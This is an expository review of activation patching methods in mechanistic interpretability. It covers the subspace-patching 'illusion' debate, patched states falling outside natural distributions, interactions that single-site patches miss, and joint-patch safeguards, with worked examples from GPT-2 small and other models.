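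The transfer test detected this in all six. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between runs, while edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Transfer between rules averaged −6%, compared with 81% to 97% for word frequency. This is good evidence that the test can detect separate mechanisms when they barely overlap. A partial difference in a large pretrained model would be harder to detect.

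The transfer test in the copying experiment could miss an advantage of less than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together, so two circuits that use the same edge at different positions would look the same. The core's accuracy also depends on the replacement values. When the researchers used averages instead of values from another prompt, accuracy fell close to zero in the three largest models.

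A second task, in which the models had to choose between "is" and "are", gave similar transfer results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not compare the two ways of scoring on that task, so their evidence for the inflation comes only from the copying task.

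## Whether finer patches support stronger conclusions

Finer patches seem to narrow down what caused a change in the answer. If replacing a whole layer changes the answer, any part of the layer could be responsible, while replacing a single direction within it seems to leave only one candidate. However, patching part of a vector mixes values from two runs, and the network may never produce that mixture by itself. Patching one small site at a time also reveals little about how several sites act together.

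### A direction that works when its whole layer does not

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied patches along one direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one, the patch moves the receiving run's vector along $v$ until it matches the donor's:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{receiving}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{donor}} - v\cdot h_{\text{receiving}}\big)\,v$$

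The patch can change the answer only if the two runs differ along $v$ and later components respond to changes along $v$. A successful patch does not show that the network itself uses $v$ to carry the information, because $v$ may be the sum of two unrelated directions, each with only one of these properties. These are a "disconnected" direction, which differs between the runs but has no effect on later components, and a "dormant" direction, which would affect later components but hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

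For example, suppose a small network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $-2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is always zero in unpatched runs, so the output equals the third. Let $x$ be 1 in the receiving run and 5 in the donor run. Patching along $v = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt2$ then adds $(2, -2, 0)$ to the receiving run's hidden values.

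| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction $v$, within units 1 and 2 | (3, −2, 1) | 5 |

The patch along $v$ produces the donor's answer without changing the third unit, which carries the answer in every ordinary run. It works by moving the second unit to −2, a value that no input produces. Replacing the first two units completely has no effect, so the coarser patch is more accurate here.

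Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP block to make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the donor prompt's order. The block has four times as many hidden neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neuron space don't affect the block's output. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream after layer 8. They applied all patches at the last token, on prompts that differed only in the order of the names.

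| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Preferred name reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, all | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP neurons, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the residual stream, removing the part that doesn't affect the Name Movers' queries makes little difference. In the MLP block, removing the part that the output matrix ignores eliminates most of the effect, and replacing all the neurons makes the model slightly more confident in its original answer.

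Makelov and colleagues expect such directions wherever an MLP block that plays no part in a task sits between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream. The block receives that signal as input, so its neurons vary with it, and its output matrix can write almost any vector, including a copy of the signal. They also found a more effective direction in an MLP with random weights, after adding the changes in its output to the real block's output. The effect therefore seems to depend more on where the block sits than on what it has learned.

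### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for these results. In their view, such directions are facts about how a network spreads information over many neurons. The states that real inputs produce have no reason to avoid the directions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually have an ignored part. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the original paper.)

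They also argue that removing the ignored part is a bad test, because it rejects a direction that everyone accepts. In the tiny network, the third unit clearly carries the answer. Patching along it gives 5, but patching with only the part that affects the output gives 1.8. (They use a weight of 2 instead of −2, which does not change this number.)

This calculation depends on whether the remaining part of the vector is rescaled to length one. Without rescaling, that part is shorter than one, which weakens the patch. Wu, Geiger and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the output is then exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and it gives 2.6 without. So the test accepts both directions with rescaling and rejects both without it. A network with a single output has only one direction that matters, so it is too simple to show whether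 the test works in GPT-2.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. Patching the MLP direction reversed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. But a patch can halve the logit difference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues respond that one component at one token rarely determines the answer alone, so a 46.7% fall in the logit difference is large. That seems right, and they measured the fall on a sentence template they had not used in training.

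The original paper also reports a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, in which patches along trained directions switched the model from one fact to another. The reply is more convincing here, because Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only copy over the donor's answer, and there is little reason to expect it to work for other facts.

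Both sides agree that the residual stream carries information about the order of the names and that layer 8's MLP block carries almost none. They disagree about how to describe a patch that makes the block behave as if it carried this information. The patch supports the claim that changing $v$ can change the answer. Showing that the network normally uses $v$ requires further evidence, such as the finding that the S-Inhibition heads are the only heads whose contribution to the residual-stream direction depends on the order of the names.

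The reply itself contains evidence against choosing the smallest possible site. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues trained a direction in layer 8's whole attention output, patching it gave the intended answer 48% of the time. Directions in single heads scored 0%, and a direction across heads 8.6 and 8.10, the layer's two S-Inhibition heads, scored less than 20%. But this score also counts only changed answers, so a head whose patch moved the logit difference halfway would also score 0%.

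### States that the network never reaches

Grant and colleagues later asked how often interventions produce unnatural states. They prove that some combination of coordinates from different natural states will fall outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. For example, suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred on zero. A patch that takes the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre.

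Replacing a site's whole vector with a donor's avoids this problem, because the site took that value in the donor run. The network as a whole may still enter an unnatural state, since its other components keep their values from the receiving run.

Grant and colleagues tested three common methods and found that the altered states lay measurably outside the natural distribution. This shift is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers, and it may also be harmless if those layers depend only on a property the patch preserves, such as whether a coordinate is positive. It is misleading if the patch produces the expected answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive.

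Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that assigns an input to class A if the activations of three hidden units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural states. The researchers compute the average difference between the classes and add it to each class B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
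| Class A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first state, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second state, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts change the answer to A. In the first, the third unit causes the entire change, although it is inactive on every natural input. This can't be seen from the answers alone.

A patch that creates an unnatural state may also look successful on one set of prompts but fail on another. In an extended version of the network, an additional signal can push the answer to a third class, C. No natural state leads to C while this signal is below 1, but the first shifted state does once the signal exceeds 0.75.

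The proposed remedy applies to methods that train the directions to patch. Researchers add a penalty that grows as the patched vector $\hat h$ moves away from $h_{\text{CL}}$, the average of natural vectors that have the intended combination of properties:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{behaviour}} + \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

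A small penalty reduced the divergence in a Llama-based language model without lowering the accuracy of the patches. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the penalty used alone cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also transferred better to classes left out of training.

The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out, and it applies equally to harmless and harmful divergence. An average of natural states may also be a poor target. In the three-unit example, the average of the two class A states sums to exactly 0, so the network would not assign it to class A. Grant and colleagues also suggest checking which units become active only under the patch, which tests more directly for the problem in that example.

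### What patching one site at a time can miss

Even if every patch leaves the network in a natural state, the evidence may still be incomplete. Suppose that replacing the output of one head raises the logit difference by 0.5. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether the head would still contribute 0.5 after a change to an earlier head. Researchers often assume that it would when they combine separately measured effects to explain a circuit.

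Take two sites, A and B, where A feeds into B, and summarise their outputs by the numbers $a$ and $b$. Their values in the unpatched run are $a_0$ and $b_0$. Suppose that B responds to A along a straight line, which mathematicians call an affine connection:

$$b = ma + c$$

Patching A and letting B recompute can only reach states on this line. Patching B leaves A alone, so it can only reach states where $a = a_0$. Now take any hypothesis $f(a,b)$ about the logit difference and add a new term:

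$$f(a,b) + \lambda\,(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

The second bracket is zero after a patch on A, and the first is zero after a patch on B, so the two hypotheses predict the same result for every single-site patch, whatever the value of $\lambda$. For example, let $a_0$, $b_0$ and $c$ be 0, and let $m$ and $\lambda$ be 1.

| Patch | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | $a+b+a(b-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
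| A set to 1, B recomputes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B set to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A set to 1, B held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A set to 1, B set to 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Only the last two rows can distinguish the hypotheses. This interaction is similar to the one between a head's pattern and its values, but it occurs between two separate sites.

Measuring A's direct effect with B held fixed misses different hypotheses than letting B recompute does, so it isn't a strictly better test. When B is held fixed, the test can't detect the term $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$.

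Kadu and colleagues also count how much remains invisible. A general cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients. An invisible polynomial is zero on both lines, so it must have both brackets as factors. Their product has degree 2, so in a cubic it can be multiplied by any linear combination of 1, $a$ and $b$. That leaves 3 of the 10 dimensions undetermined.

With $k$ sites and straight-line connections, each site's patches lie on one line through the unpatched state. A cubic along a line has four coefficients, but all the lines share the constant term, which is the value at the unpatched state, so together they determine only $1 + 3k$ coefficients.

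| Sites | Dimensions of the cubic hypotheses | Determined by single-site patches | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 (30.0%) |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 (50.0%) |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 22 (62.9%) |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 40 (71.4%) |

These percentages measure how many kinds of hypothesis the data leave open, not the probability that a circuit explanation is wrong, since a real network may have no such interactions. Holding B fixed also leaves 3 of 10 dimensions open, but running both versions leaves only 1 open if the connection isn't flat. Patching both sites together, with at least four different values for each, determines all 10 dimensions.

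The connection doesn't have to be a straight line. Single-site patches miss only polynomials of degree 5 or higher for an idealised normalisation step. For an idealised softmax, they miss no polynomials, because the states follow a curve that satisfies no polynomial equation.

### How visible the interaction is in real models

Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs across five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each run patched the outputs of two attention blocks and summarised each output by how directly it favoured one answer over the other. In these models B's responses scatter around a line instead of lying exactly on it, so single-site patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses in every run.

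Single-site patches often provided very weak evidence. Kadu and colleagues estimated the invisible term from the recorded states and compared its mean square under joint and single-site patches. The mean square was more than ten times larger under joint patches in 171 of the 185 runs. In 180 runs, the ratio was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen polynomials. The comparison does not show whether the network contains such an interaction, but if it does, joint patches would usually reveal it much more clearly.

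They chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and they left out runs in which joint patches barely changed the output. The 185 runs cover only 38 distinct combinations of model, task and prompt, and in 28 of these every run passed the tenfold threshold.

Comparisons like this depend on how far the patches move the values. At first, joint patches seemed to constrain some other polynomial unusually poorly in 105 of the runs. But the single-site patches had gone past the donor's values by half the distance between the two runs, while the joint patches had stopped at the donor's values. When Kadu and colleagues gave both kinds of patch the same range, the number of such runs fell to 9.

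### The four-point contrast

There is a direct way to find out whether B's effect depends on A. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference with A's output set to $u$ and B's to $v$, and let 0 stand for a site's own output in the unpatched run. The four-point contrast is

$$T(u,v) = \big[Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\big] - \big[Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\big]$$

The first bracket is B's effect after a change to A, and the second is B's effect without that change. In the numerical example above, $T$ is $(4-1)-(3-0) = 0$ for the first hypothesis and $(6-0)-(3-0) = 3$ for the second. Ordinary single-site patches give only the second bracket, so computing $T$ takes two more runs for each pair of values. $T$ can be computed on complete output vectors and does not require researchers to summarise a site by one number.

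Kadu and colleagues applied it to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, pairing the four S-Inhibition heads with the three Name Movers. After screening, they had 31 combinations of a head pair and a prompt, each with 256 joint patches. In the median combination, the contrast had a root mean square (a typical size that gives large values extra weight) of 0.00709 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest contrast from a single patch in a combination was typically 17.4% of that effect, and no contrast exceeded about 0.30 logits.

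So the two heads' outputs affect the answer almost additively. This is consistent with the finding that S-Inhibition heads work mainly by changing the Name Movers' queries, because the experiment fixed the Name Mover's output, which removes that influence. It tests only whether a fixed Name Mover output has the same effect when an S-Inhibition head's output changes.

A statistical model could not replace the extra runs. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic to the single-site data and used it to predict the contrasts, but its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero every time.

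They then preregistered their criteria and repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts, three from each of eight sentence templates. In all eight templates, the median contrast was below both limits, 0.10 logits and 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect. The first limit was loose, at more than ten times the original median. The second was stricter, but the full range is about 6.5 times the typical effect, so a contrast of about 6.5% of the typical effect would still have passed.

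The comparison with control heads is inconclusive. As controls, Kadu and colleagues paired the same Name Movers with four early heads that have no known role in the task. All 281 measurements on the circuit's heads exceeded ten times the rounding noise, but only 111 of the 268 control measurements did. The controls' contrasts appear smaller, but many were too close to the noise to compare reliably. The control heads are also in layers 0 to 3, while the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so even a clear difference might have come from depth.

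Kadu and colleagues still call the overall result exploratory because their registered rules required every criterion to pass. But the evidence that these interactions are small on average is fairly good, and it doesn't depend on how the control heads behave.

### When the rest of the network changes

A head's effect can vary with context even when its interaction with another head is small. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) used a similar four-run comparison on the same task, but changed everything outside the chosen head by switching to a prompt with three unrelated names. Restoring Name Mover 9.9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in the intact run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The interaction was therefore −2.281, nearly as large in magnitude as the first effect.

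This is compatible with the 2.62% because Kadu and colleagues changed one earlier head at a time, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues changed all the other heads and the MLP blocks. Of the 144 heads, head 9.9 ranks first under one patch and twelfth under the other.

Groups of heads can also interact strongly. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from the corrupted run lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing the outputs of only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted, a reversal that a list of single-head effects would not have revealed.

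Donor prompts that closely resemble the receiving prompt reduce such interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of these interactions is limited by how far the head's output moves, how far everything else moves, and how sharply the model's response curves in between. When the prompts differed in one singular or plural word, ranking heads by restoring them gave almost the same order as ranking them by corrupting them, with a correlation of 0.996. With unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509. But similar prompts can cause patching to miss part of the mechanism. If the donor only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, and all four induction heads drop out of the 26 highest-ranked heads.

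### Testing a fine-grained claim at two levels

A simple safeguard is to patch both the small site and the component that contains it. In GPT-2's layer 8, patching the MLP direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the full set of neurons raised it by 8%. Such a disagreement is a reason to doubt the direction, but it doesn't prove that the direction is misleading, because the component may also contain a second real signal that cancels the first. To tell these cases apart, researchers can check whether the component's output varies along the direction in unpatched runs. In this case, the MLP block's output hardly varied along the direction until the patch.

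Agreement between the two levels is reassuring but not conclusive, because a hidden pathway might happen to produce the right answer. Comparing the patched states with natural ones and repeating the patch in new contexts also helps. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, which prevents earlier components from bypassing the patch at that token but doesn't guarantee that the patched state is natural.

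Joint patches are worth the extra runs when a claim combines effects that researchers measured separately, such as a claim that two heads each add a certain amount to the answer. Testing every combination is impractical, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups could interact strongly even if every pair interacted weakly. Researchers therefore have to choose the combinations that their explanation depends on, and vary the rest of the prompt enough to find where the measured effects stop holding.
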